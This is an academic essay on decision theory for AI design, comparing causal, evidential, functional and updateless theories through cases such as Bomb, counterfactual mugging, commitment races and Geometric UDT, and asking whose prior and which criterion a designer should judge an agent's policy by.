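Changing an agent's values also affects what it does elsewhere. In the earlier blackmail case, a CDT agent will refuse only if it dislikes giving in more than it dislikes losing an extra $50 million. It will then also refuse a blackmailer who releases the virus without predicting its response, and so lose $50 million that a policy selector would have saved. The designer has given the agent a slightly different goal, and the agent will serve the original one less well whenever pride or generosity works against it.

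Schwarz also doubts that FDT is the theory an engineer would choose. In a case he calls Procreation, someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, though still better than never existing. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, they would probably never have been born, so under FDT they should have children. A CDT agent stays childless and lives happily. The agent's code can't affect what the father did, so an engineer who cares about this agent's welfare would prefer CDT here.

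A reader objected that the family could never have existed, because the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he never meant the correlation to be perfect, and the situation is possible if it is imperfect. A follower of FDT can also say that the policy brings many people into existence, which counts in its favour. But an engineer who is already writing the agent's code doesn't need to secure its existence.

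### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case called Bomb, in which following the best policy means accepting a horrible death. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so reputation doesn't matter.

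Under CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, it should take Left, because if its algorithm were to output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

Left is overwhelmingly the better policy. Let D be the loss from death by the bomb, in dollars. An agent that takes Left even when it sees the bomb has an expected loss of D/10²⁴, and one that takes Right loses $100. Left therefore has the lower expected loss as long as D is below $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual output. A designer who follows causal decision theory and writes the code before the prediction will also install this policy. The two sides disagree only about whether the unlucky agent that sees the bomb and takes Left acts rationally.

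MacAskill says that this agent acts irrationally because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain about the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Garfinkel relies on a similar principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", under which a decision that will definitely make things worse is never rational.

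In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski appeals to the rule mentioned earlier, that a decision problem must include a way of putting agents into it. The description of Bomb implies that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb. If a trillion trillion of them went through the set-up, about one would burn and the rest would each save $100. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet with excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet foolish. If MacAskill had left out the predictor and said only that Left kills and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. Under CDT and EDT, the two descriptions give the same problem.

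The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gambler can't undo the bet, while the agent can still walk away for $100. A researcher at MIRI gave a closer comparison in the same discussion. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. If the agent loses, it can refuse to pay. If it wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying after a loss, so an agent that follows the principle gains nothing, and it does worse even though nobody's life is at stake. But the bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, so it will not persuade anyone who would refuse to pay in that case.

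Another commenter suspected that Bomb is persuasive because we grasp tiny probabilities poorly. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though the risk is negligible. We might find taking Left less absurd if it meant a $1,000 fine instead of death, but Guaranteed Payoffs would still rule it out because it costs $900 more than Right.

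The original description also doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor then leaves Left empty unless she errs, in which case the agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to take Right. UDT gives the same answer as MacAskill in this version. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* excludes it by stipulating that the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

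In that version, an agent that sees the bomb may itself be the simulation. One commenter thought that a selfish person should still take Right, because doing so saves their life if they are real and makes no difference to their own fate if they are simulated. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for a theory of human choice but not for AI, since a designer has little reason to build an agent with such values.

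Demski also uses global CDT to argue against MacAskill. If global CDT can evaluate anything, it can evaluate the output that an algorithm gives for a particular input. When the predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent, the output with the best effects is "Left", but the act with the best effects is taking Right, and the agent can't output one and do the other. MacAskill can reply that the output and the act are still two different things to evaluate, but the agent has only one choice to make, and global CDT has no rule for which evaluation should guide that choice.

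### Self-effacing criteria

A criterion is self-effacing if it recommends that people not decide by it. CDT is self-effacing for anyone who expects future predictors to examine them. Supporters of FDT count this against CDT, while CDT's defenders object that FDT and UDT recommend a certain loss in the Bomb case. Garfinkel thinks no criterion can avoid both problems, so we have to decide which matters more. He considers recommending a certain loss worse, though he says this is only an intuition.

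According to Garfinkel, the argument against CDT needs an extra premise. CDT is self-effacing, meaning that it recommends deciding in some other way, but this shows that CDT is false only if a correct criterion can't be self-effacing. Few philosophers accept such a premise in ethics. Utilitarianism often recommends following ordinary moral rules, because calculating the consequences of every act takes a lot of effort and people distrust those who do it. Most philosophers don't think this refutes utilitarianism. Parfit imagined a universe ruled by Satan, who finds out which moral theory is true and ensures that believing it has bad effects by the theory's own standard. The theory would then recommend believing something else, but it would still be true.

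Bensinger replied that the general policy of obeying "Don't Make Things Worse" makes things worse, and that CDT itself recommends abandoning the policy in future cases. The successor a CDT agent builds will knowingly accept losses whenever a predictor has read its code. In Bensinger's view, someone who adopts the successor's procedure gives up what made CDT attractive and also does less well than a follower of FDT. Garfinkel can answer that the principle is about which acts are rational, and that he never claimed the best procedure would obey it.

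The comparison with utilitarianism supports Garfinkel only up to a point. Rules of thumb in chess and ethics mostly help people do what the criterion recommends. A player who keeps the queen back wins more games, and a person who never lies usually produces more happiness. A one-boxing procedure, by contrast, violates CDT's criterion every time it runs. It makes the agent richer by putting a full box in front of the agent, not by improving the choice the agent then makes. A closer parallel is a parent whose love for a child does great good overall but sometimes leads them to save the child when they could have saved several strangers. Parfit thought such an act could be wrong even though it came from motives that it would be wrong to lose. People who agree with him already accept that the best motives can lead to wrong acts, so they have little reason to object to CDT for implying that the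 best decision procedure can lead to irrational ones.

### One agent or a series of agents

Demski's 2026 essay argues against the idea that updateless and updating theories merely answer different questions. If the best design and the rational act differ, an agent that follows both pieces of advice will try to bind its later self, and the later self will try to get free. Demski thinks an agent's choices should serve a shared purpose, and sees this conflict as a sign of bad advice.

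An agent fails one of the tests Demski suggests if another pattern of choices would be better by the standards it holds at every point where it decides. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, the chooser who sees heads and the chooser who sees tails would both be better off if both paid, so an updating CDT agent, which always refuses, fails the test. In the original version, paying leaves the chooser who sees tails worse off, so an agent that refuses passes.

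The test therefore doesn't establish full updatelessness, and Demski doesn't say that it does. He sketches a more general account in which agents may be unsure what they care about. If an agent cares about the same average over possible worlds every time it makes a decision, it should be updateless. An agent that cares only about the real world can update. Demski describes this account as unfinished.

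In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational to think or want now depends only on one's present state of mind, so a person's choices over time don't have to fit together. A person's beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's. Yesterday's plan may be useful evidence, but one isn't rationally required to follow it today. One of Hedden's reasons is that identity over time can be unclear. If a machine made two copies of someone and destroyed the original, it might be impossible to say which copy, if either, was the same person, but we could still say what each copy ought to believe.

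On this view, the chooser who sees heads and the chooser who sees tails are like two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma. If both refuse, both do badly, but neither makes a mistake. Hedden's argument from copying also fits software well, because people often copy, pause and restart programs.

However, the designer writes the code for all of these choosers and cares how well they do together. Even if each chooser is responsible only for itself, the designer has no reason to build choosers that undo one another's work. Demski's requirement is therefore convincing as a rule for design, whether or not Hedden is right about rationality. It supports a conclusion about rationality only if we also accept that good advice is advice to the whole agent, which Hedden denies.

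### Letting the agent suspect that it is a simulation

The separation would matter less if CDT recommended the same acts as the best policy. Cooper and colleagues try to get this result by appealing to the agent's beliefs about which of several possible copies or simulations it is (its self-locating beliefs), as in the earlier discussion of Retro Blackmail.

In one example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 75% accurate because it tosses a coin to decide how to act. On heads, it fills the large box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

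There is always one real agent, and half the time there is also a simulated one, so the expected number of choosers is 1.5. Under a rule called generalised thirding, an agent's confidence that it is in a given position equals that position's share of the expected number of choosers. Here, its confidence that it is simulated is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 for the real agent if the chooser is simulated, and costs $1,000 if the chooser is real:

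1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Multiplying the expected gain from one-boxing by the 1.5 expected choosers gives $499,000, which is the difference between the two policies. With these beliefs, CDT gives the effects of the choice the same relative weights as the calculation made in advance.

Cooper and colleagues' general result holds for a similar reason. CDT's recommendation depends on how the policy's value, judged in advance, would change if the agent became slightly more likely to choose each act. No such change improves the best policy, so CDT doesn't recommend departing from it. If the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, the agent gives some weight to the possibility that it is the prediction itself, or a twin who thinks alike, and that weight depends on how strongly the other party's behaviour varies with its own.

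The proofs require that the agent can randomise, that each party randomises afresh every time it acts, and that the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. A predictor that fills the box only if the agent is certain to take one box violates the last condition, because its behaviour jumps when the probability of taking one box reaches 1. When behaviour jumps, in some problems CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs count as reasonable here if the agent always gives some weight to being an exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

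Even when the conditions hold, CDT can also accept worse policies, as in Retro Blackmail, because it considers only small changes. Cooper and colleagues describe a bank robber whose twin reasons much as she does but is less decisive. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth roughly 2.19. With the modified beliefs, CDT accepts this policy, but it also accepts always defecting, which is worth 2.08. It even accepts the worst policy available, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth 1.68.

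Bomb has the same feature if the simulation sees the bomb and the agent cares only about what happens to the real person. An agent that expects to take Left reasons that it is almost certainly simulated, since a real agent sees the bomb only when the predictor errs. If it is simulated, taking Left keeps the real box empty, so CDT recommends Left. An agent that expects to take Right reasons that the real agent sees the bomb too, so there is an even chance that it is real. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if the choice is simulated and kill it if the choice is real, so CDT recommends Right. Either policy is stable once the agent expects to follow it, so a designer who wants the better one has to give the agent that expectation as well as the theory.

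The policy that Cooper and colleagues recover is best by an evidential standard. The modified beliefs would lead the agent to one-box even if the predictor relied on the agent's genes, so a causal designer who arrives after the prediction would not want to install those beliefs.

It is also unclear whether an agent should believe that it might be a prediction when nobody has simulated it. Wyeth would take one box because he thinks there is about a 50% chance that he is in Omega's simulation, but he would take both if he knew that he wasn't. He thinks this reasoning would not apply if Omega read his neurons directly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything sure to behave as it does, simulation or not. Someone who rejects this suggestion will see the modified beliefs as false beliefs that happen to produce good behaviour. A designer can still install them, but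 the agent may lose them if it learns how the prediction was made.

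## Whose beliefs a policy should be judged by

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that is best by the prior, so it recommends nothing until someone supplies a prior. In counterfactual mugging, let p be the prior probability of heads, the side on which Omega hands over $10,000. Being an agent that pays the $100 on tails is then worth

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100

which is positive only if p is above 1/101. Descriptions of the problem call the coin fair, and readers assume that the agent's prior agrees. A designer can't assume this. Suppose the designer is confident that the coin is fair, but the agent starts out giving heads a probability of 1/200. By the designer's prior, paying is worth $4,950. By the agent's prior, it is worth −$49.50, so the agent refuses. It has followed UDT faithfully, and in the designer's view it has thrown away $4,950. If we swap the two priors,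 the agent pays, and the designer thinks this wastes $49.50.

An agent that updates on tails refuses under either prior. The disagreement arises only for agents that select policies, the kind the earlier arguments support.

### Scoring an agent by the designer's prior

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) had to choose between the two priors when trying to distinguish a catastrophic AI system from a merely suboptimal one. In their model, a designer produces an agent and decides whether to deploy it. The prior is the designer's probability distribution over how the environment responds to each action, what state it will be in when the agent arrives, and how much reward each state deserves.

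Some of this uncertainty is about the world, and some exists only because the designer hasn't had time to write everything down. Marklund and colleagues call the second kind specification uncertainty. They assume that a designer could in principle state their preferences as a computer program, but doesn't know which program would be right before doing the work.

They define performance as

V = E[R(H)]

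where H is the sequence of states that results from the agent's policy, and R adds up the true reward along that sequence, counting later rewards for less. The expectation E averages over the designer's prior. It also averages over the policies the agent might turn out to have, since these depend on what the designer puts into it. V therefore scores a way of designing agents, judged before the designer has started to think about the design, and not one finished policy.

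Marklund and colleagues explain in an appendix why the prior shouldn't be the agent's. Earlier papers often treat the prior as a distribution that the designer installs in the agent. But an installed prior is just one component of the algorithm that produces the agent's policy. It is part of what we are evaluating, so it makes little sense to judge the policy by it. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's beliefs instead, and would also accept a third party's.

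Judging a policy by the agent's own prior fails in the coin example, because the agent that gives heads a probability of 1/200 has chosen perfectly by that standard. As Demski told MacAskill, every UDT agent chooses perfectly by its own prior, so this standard can't help a designer choose between UDT agents with different priors.

The environments in this model respond only to the agent's actions, so no one in them reads its code. The reasoning about priors doesn't depend on that restriction, and a designer can take the same average over worlds that contain predictors. Timing is a more serious difference, because V is defined from a standpoint before testing. A designer who discovers during testing that the coin is biased should use that discovery when installing the code. The designer can therefore use V to compare design methods, but should choose a particular program using their beliefs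 at the moment of installation.

### Priors that are too broad

The designer could try to install their own prior in the agent, as an imaginary critic proposes in Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). An agent with a broader prior than the designer's would sacrifice utility for the sake of worlds the designer doesn't believe in, and one with a better-informed prior would turn down bargains the designer would endorse. But no one knows how to write down a person's prior, and an agent that has to learn about the world needs to start with a broad one.

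Demski's Lizard World shows how a broad prior can mislead a UDT agent. The agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up among lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy for Earth is to update. If the reward is more than $4,950, a UDT agent on Earth refuses Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth. Making the lizards less likely doesn't help if the imagined reward is large enough, which at a probability of one in a million means about $5 billion. A designer could delete the lizards by hand, but a prior that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis will include many similar scenarios.

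Demski's critic replies that UDT departs from the locally best act only for a good reason, and that the lizards' reward is such a reason. A designer who believed in the lizards would agree, but one who doesn't will see an agent losing money to creatures that exist only in its prior. So Demski denies that a reason found in the prior is always a good one.

In another of Demski's cases, the prior is sensible. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because a single coin toss landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have spent $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed.

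An agent could avoid this by updating after a delay. Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent follows UDT at each moment with the prior it would have had after updating on its early observations, and the set of those observations grows without limit. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. Demski doesn't endorse the condition as a rule of rationality, and the critic objects that the agent would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it never stopped paying. Demski answered in 2024 that no one had proved that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite themselves either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT.

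### Facts that an agent can work out

Omega can use a digit of π instead of a coin. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent with an ideal prior would already know the digit and would never pay when it was on the losing side. A real agent is unsure until it calculates the digit. Defining a prior as "the beliefs held before any observation" is therefore incomplete, because someone also has to decide how much calculation those beliefs include.

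An agent can end up with less money by calculating more. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a faster computer than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor predicted. The agent can then know whether the large box is full before it chooses. If it does this calculation first and then picks the best act, it will take both boxes. Even a slow predictor can learn that such agents always take both, and will therefore leave the large box empty.

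In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that the conflict is fundamental. An agent that lets its choices depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others can then influence its choices by controlling what it learns. Ruling out such dependence in advance makes the agent harder to manipulate, but leaves it unable to adjust for whatever its early beliefs left out.

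Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed updateless agents, which have no need to avoid information. They react to news as their past selves would have wanted, so learning doesn't bring them into conflict with those selves. In Yudkowsky's view, information should harm a rational agent only if some other agent accepts a loss in order to punish it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can take in any information it likes, but said that the hard part is deciding beforehand which information should affect which choices. Different priors give different answers, and no rule gives the right answer for all of them. A prior can also lead the agent to rule out reacting to information that would have exposed the prior's mistakes.

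I think both of these points stand.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that information is safe for an agent with a sound prior, but a designer who doubts the agent's prior still faces Soto's problem.

### Commitment races

The problem gets worse when several agents try to commit themselves. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone else's bad behaviour created their present options. Such agents give in to anyone who has already made a firm threat, so each wants to make one first.

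The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 0, one who swerves while the other goes straight gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. A driver who sees that the other has thrown away the steering wheel does best to swerve, so each has a reason to throw away their own wheel before looking. For a driver who expects to swerve unless they commit, committing has the higher expected payoff if they think the other is more than 90% likely to yield. If both drivers think this, both will commit and they will crash.

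A driver benefits from early ignorance here because once she knows the other has committed, she can no longer deter that commitment. Thinking hard about the opponent can have the same effect as looking, since it may reveal that the opponent has committed. A policy selector with a crude prior may therefore commit after very little thought.

Designers can get into such a race too, because installing code is a way of committing. The opponent who resolved to refuse anything below $9.99, whatever code the designer wrote, had won such a race. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems able to make credible commitments, for example through the successors they build, could lock in incompatible demands. The same ability could help them cooperate, as it does for programs that read each other's code.

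People disagree about whether very capable agents would fall into this trap. Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would surely find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough, because the task gets harder as the other players improve, as it does when a Go player faces a copy of itself rather than a human. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent shouldn't simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends the solution only as a way to keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

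### Priors that an agent can revise

Several proposals let an agent keep some of the benefits of policy selection without freezing everything it believes at the start.

One of Soto's readers suggested updating on computations but not on observations. The agent keeps its prior about physical events such as coin tosses, but accepts the result of every calculation it makes. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays Omega after an ordinary toss. It refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit of π, a loss the reader was willing to accept. Soto objected that philosophers have found no sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might still exploit what this one learns by thinking. The reader answered that the line is clear enough for a given program, because observations reach it through an input channel and it does the calculations itself.

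An agent of this kind can also keep searching for a better policy for as long as it has time. It always acts on the best one it has found so far, as judged by the same prior about physical events. Further thought may change which policy it considers best, so a rival can't count on it to keep to an early plan. This protects the agent from its own hasty commitments but makes its threats and promises less credible.

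Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that an agent choose its policy after a limited amount of thought. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent acts on the beliefs that a much longer run produces. If the short run can't work out the digit of π, the agent adopts the policy of paying. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor, the agent takes one box if the short run is short enough for the predictor to reproduce.

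Demski calls this a dirty trick, because nothing in the proposal determines how long the short run should be. After a very short run, the agent still takes absurd possibilities seriously when it chooses its policy, but after a longer one, it may already know things it would have done better to ignore. When someone suggested that the agent use several stages, Soto replied that extra stages don't remove this trade-off, and that no general solution exists for an agent that doesn't already know what it should update on.

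Open-minded updatelessness addresses possibilities that never occurred to the agent. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses a game of Chicken with the payoffs given above. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly, then moves first. A normal opponent swerves if Alice's policy is never to give way, and goes straight if she would give way. A "crazy" opponent always goes straight. If c is the prior probability that the opponent is crazy, never giving way is worth −10c to Alice, and giving way to an opponent who goes straight is worth −1. She should therefore give way if c is above 1/10.

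Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans never to give way and expects the other driver to swerve, but the other driver goes straight, and she realizes that he might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep to the plan, while an open-minded one would ask what prior it should have started with if it had known about crazy opponents, and follow the policy that is best by that prior. If Alice decides that c should have been 1/2, never giving way is worth −5, so she swerves.

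Alice still doesn't update on the other driver going straight. If she decides that c should have been 5%, never giving way is worth −0.5, so she keeps going straight. She then crashes into a driver she can tell is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved.

Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. If she would give way on learning about crazy opponents, a normal opponent can go straight in order to teach her about them, which lowers her payoff by 1. Macé and colleagues still prefer the exploitable version to another they describe, which ignores a new possibility whenever taking it into account would make the agent exploitable. With c at 1/2, that second version of Alice never gives way, so her expected payoff under her own revised prior is −5 instead of −1.

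They leave open how Alice should work out what her prior ought to have been. Under one popular rule, a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones, but the new possibility may be evidence about them. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that the usual arguments about how to respond to evidence support several different rules for this case. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one method of adding hypotheses along the way loses the standard guarantee that a learner's beliefs will converge on the truth, though a modified method keeps a form of it. A designer who wants an open-minded agent must therefore choose both a prior and a rule for revising it.

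### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* is meant for a designer who wants the agent to learn what people value. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will find out which almost as soon as it starts. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, UDT gives the obvious policy of making whichever one people turn out to value, which has an expected value of 95.

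The result changes if, under each hypothesis, what happens in the other possible world also counts. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if we value rainbows and nothing if we value puppies, so its expected value is 100. Learning our values and acting on them is still worth only 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. The agent looks for policies that improve on this for both and chooses the one with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, more rainbows mean fewer puppies, so the agent keeps to the fallback. If each world also had some land that was useless for the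 thing favoured there but good for the other, both hypotheses would gain from using it, and the agent would do so.

The outcome still maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which represents our actual beliefs. Here the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, or about 53%, which makes the agent indifferent between making more of one thing and more of the other. Shifting the prior by less than three percentage points is enough to stop the agent from ignoring the puppy hypothesis.

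A reader objected that if both worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, always making rainbows is simply correct. Demski agreed that it would be if the even odds described our preferences, but argued that if they describe our uncertainty about our true values, we know that Geometric UDT serves those values better, whatever they are. That holds in comparison with the updating policy, which Geometric UDT never does worse than under any hypothesis, but not in comparison with always making rainbows, which is worth twice as much if we value rainbows. Geometric UDT protects against the worst case but gives up some expected utility, and a designer has to decide whether the protection is worth that loss.

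The method also fails if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can then beat the fallback under both, so the product of gains is always zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses to the fallback. Demski notes that this will be common with the very broad sets of hypotheses used in machine learning.

The division into hypotheses matters as well. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, the tails hypothesis gains nothing from paying, and the agent refuses. If they fall under a single hypothesis, it pays. The proposals therefore differ over Omega's request even when everyone agrees that the coin is fair:

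| Proposal | What stays fixed | What the agent revises | Pays after tails? | Pays over a digit of π it has calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | the whole prior | nothing in the prior | yes | yes, if the prior is unsure of the digit |
| Updating on computations only | the prior about physical events | mathematical beliefs, and the policy as its search continues | yes | no |
| Policy chosen after a short run | the policy | the beliefs that the policy uses | yes | yes, if the digit was too hard for the short run |
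| Open-minded updatelessness | the starting point from which it judges policies | the possibilities it considers and their priors | yes | left open |
| Geometric UDT | the hypotheses and their honest prior | the beliefs behind the fallback | only if one hypothesis covers both results | only if one hypothesis covers both values |

### Binding an agent that will know more

A designer can bind an agent more tightly in some situations than in others. Some policies are best under almost any prior that the designer might come to accept. Paying Omega is better for any p above 1/101, and in the virus case, refusing is better as long as the researcher misreads fewer than two thirds of refusers. The designer can be badly wrong about the odds and still be right about these policies, so fixing them carries little risk. In Alice's game, by contrast, raising c from 5% to 15% changes which policy is best.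 The right value of c depends on what kinds of opponent exist, which the agent may come to understand much better than its designer, so the designer has good reason to leave that policy open to revision.

Demski warns that an agent that updates too little may hand control to beings we don't think exist, like the lizards, while one that updates too much may miss out on cooperation with distant agents. For a designer who doubts that such cooperation is possible, updating too little is clearly the worse mistake.

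Other people can also exploit an agent's room for revision, as Alice's normal opponent does. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only if staying open took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. The last condition will often hold for software, because a fixed policy is easier for a blackmailer or trading partner to check.

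Demski suggests that the agent could learn the designer's prior. Suppose we have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is ours, but the agent will be able to. If a compromise between them would be disastrous according to the correct one, we would want the agent to find out which is correct and act on it, even if it is otherwise updateless. Demski adds that we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

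This keeps the designer's beliefs as the standard while using the agent's greater knowledge. It also requires the agent to distinguish evidence about the designer's prior from evidence about the world. If the designer's prior for heads might be either 1/2 or 1/200, an agent that sees tails could take that as evidence that the prior was 1/200 and refuse to pay, in which case it would be updating on the coin after all. To prevent this, the designer, who knows less than the agent, has to commit in advance to a rule for what may count as evidence about the prior.

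## What can justify the designer's own criterion

A designer chooses an agent's prior, or a rule for revising it, because some criterion ranks the resulting code highest. A designer who follows CDT and one who follows EDT sometimes rank programs differently, as in the game between two developers who can't read each other's code. Each can then ask why anyone should rank code the other's way.

The designer ranks programs by some criterion, C₁. To say that C₁ is better than its rivals, the designer needs a standard for ranking criteria, C₂. A critic who doubts C₂ will want a further standard, C₃, to support it, and each later standard needs another in turn. The chain goes on forever, returns to a criterion already in it, or stops at one that has no further support. Ancient sceptics raised the same possibilities about justifying any belief.

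Despite this regress, a designer can rank programs by C₁ without having defended it, just as a shopkeeper can add up a bill without proving the rules of arithmetic. But a designer who meets someone with a different criterion may have no argument that the other person has to accept.

### Deciding how to decide

A related regress could use up the designer's time. Choosing a decision procedure takes effort, so the designer should consider how much effort to spend on it, which takes effort too. The philosopher Holly Smith asked in 1991 whether this is a real problem. That same year, the economist Barton Lipman modelled an agent with beliefs about its decision procedures, about its procedures for choosing procedures, and so on without end. In this model, the agent is justified in acting once it judges an act at least as good as every alternative, including further thought at any level. The philosopher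 Hanti Lin concluded in 2014 that such thinking must end after finitely many steps, and that a reasoner may stop when further thought about how to think is no longer clearly better than acting.

Suppose a company loses $10,000 for each day it delays a release, and its designer believes that another day spent comparing criteria has a 1% chance of leading to code worth $500,000 more. The extra day has an expected benefit of $5,000 and costs $10,000, so the designer should stop. But the designer reached this answer by comparing expected values, and took the 1% for granted. Accounts like Lipman's and Lin's explain when someone who already has a way of comparing options may stop thinking, but they don't show that this way of comparing is right.

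*The AI-design regress* (Robinson, 2025) describes a regress of justification in AI design itself. Designers who want to avoid arbitrary choices need a non-arbitrary way to make each choice, then a non-arbitrary way to choose that method, and so on. Robinson argues that existing strategies for deciding where to stop are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. Most of the stopping points that decision theorists have proposed have one of these faults.

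### Success

The obvious final justification is success, which means installing whichever decision procedure earns the most. Caspar Oesterheld objects that decision theorists have no agreed measure of success, even for a single problem. He thinks settling on a measure is probably as hard as settling on a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with the theory it favours.

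Newcomb's problem supports this. In the experiments described earlier, varying the act while holding the prediction fixed favours two-boxing, and varying the decision theory favours one-boxing. Greene describes another experiment, for evidential decision theorists, in which the experimenter varies the act but holds fixed only things the act provides no evidence about. The prediction can then vary, so one-boxers get far more money. Greene calls this experiment nonstandard because it tests for a correlation instead of an effect, but adds that evidential decision theorists are unlikely to mind.

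A designer can't avoid the problem by scoring code on what it earns once installed, because the designer still has to say what else varies with the code. In the two-developer game, cooperating code earns more if we compare pairs of developers who think alike, and defecting code earns more if we change one developer's code and leave the rival's alone. Both comparisons are accurate, and a designer who doesn't already favour CDT or EDT has no reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

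We also have to decide which agents to average over. Suppose a perfect predictor offers Newcomb's problem to every two-boxing agent, but to only one in 10,000 one-boxing agents. One-boxers who get the offer win $1,000,000, and two-boxers win $1,000. If we average over all the agents built, one-boxers get $100 and two-boxers still get $1,000. Under Demski's design stance, we use the second average, because we count every history the set-up can produce. That is the right average for someone deciding what to build, but a philosopher asking what it is rational to do once the offer has arrived can reject it.

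There may also be no decision theory that performs best in every case. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a method for constructing a problem case for any decision theory, and one could take this to show that every theory is sometimes outperformed. One possible response is to adopt a standard for when two decision problems count as equivalent that would defeat the argument. Skalse describes such a standard, but it would also change how we compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem. There, the one-boxer usually faces a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so anyone who counts these as different problems can deny that the one-boxer did better at the same task.

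### Whether the theories describe the same agent

Comparing FDT with CDT raises a further difficulty, because the two may differ on what the agent is. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at MIRI and two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI sorts decision theories by whether the agent regards itself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether it reasons as in CDT or EDT, and whether it updates. This gives eight combinations, and Garrabrant thinks FDT is mostly about the first question. Demski would divide that question further, since an agent might evaluate the acts of one instance of itself, the acts of all its instances, or its whole policy.

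In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent defects if it regards itself as one physical machine and cooperates if it regards itself as the algorithm that both machines run. It uses the same principle of choice in both cases, and only its view of what it is changes. So saying FDT beats CDT here is a little like saying one utilitarian beats another because the first counts more animals as conscious.

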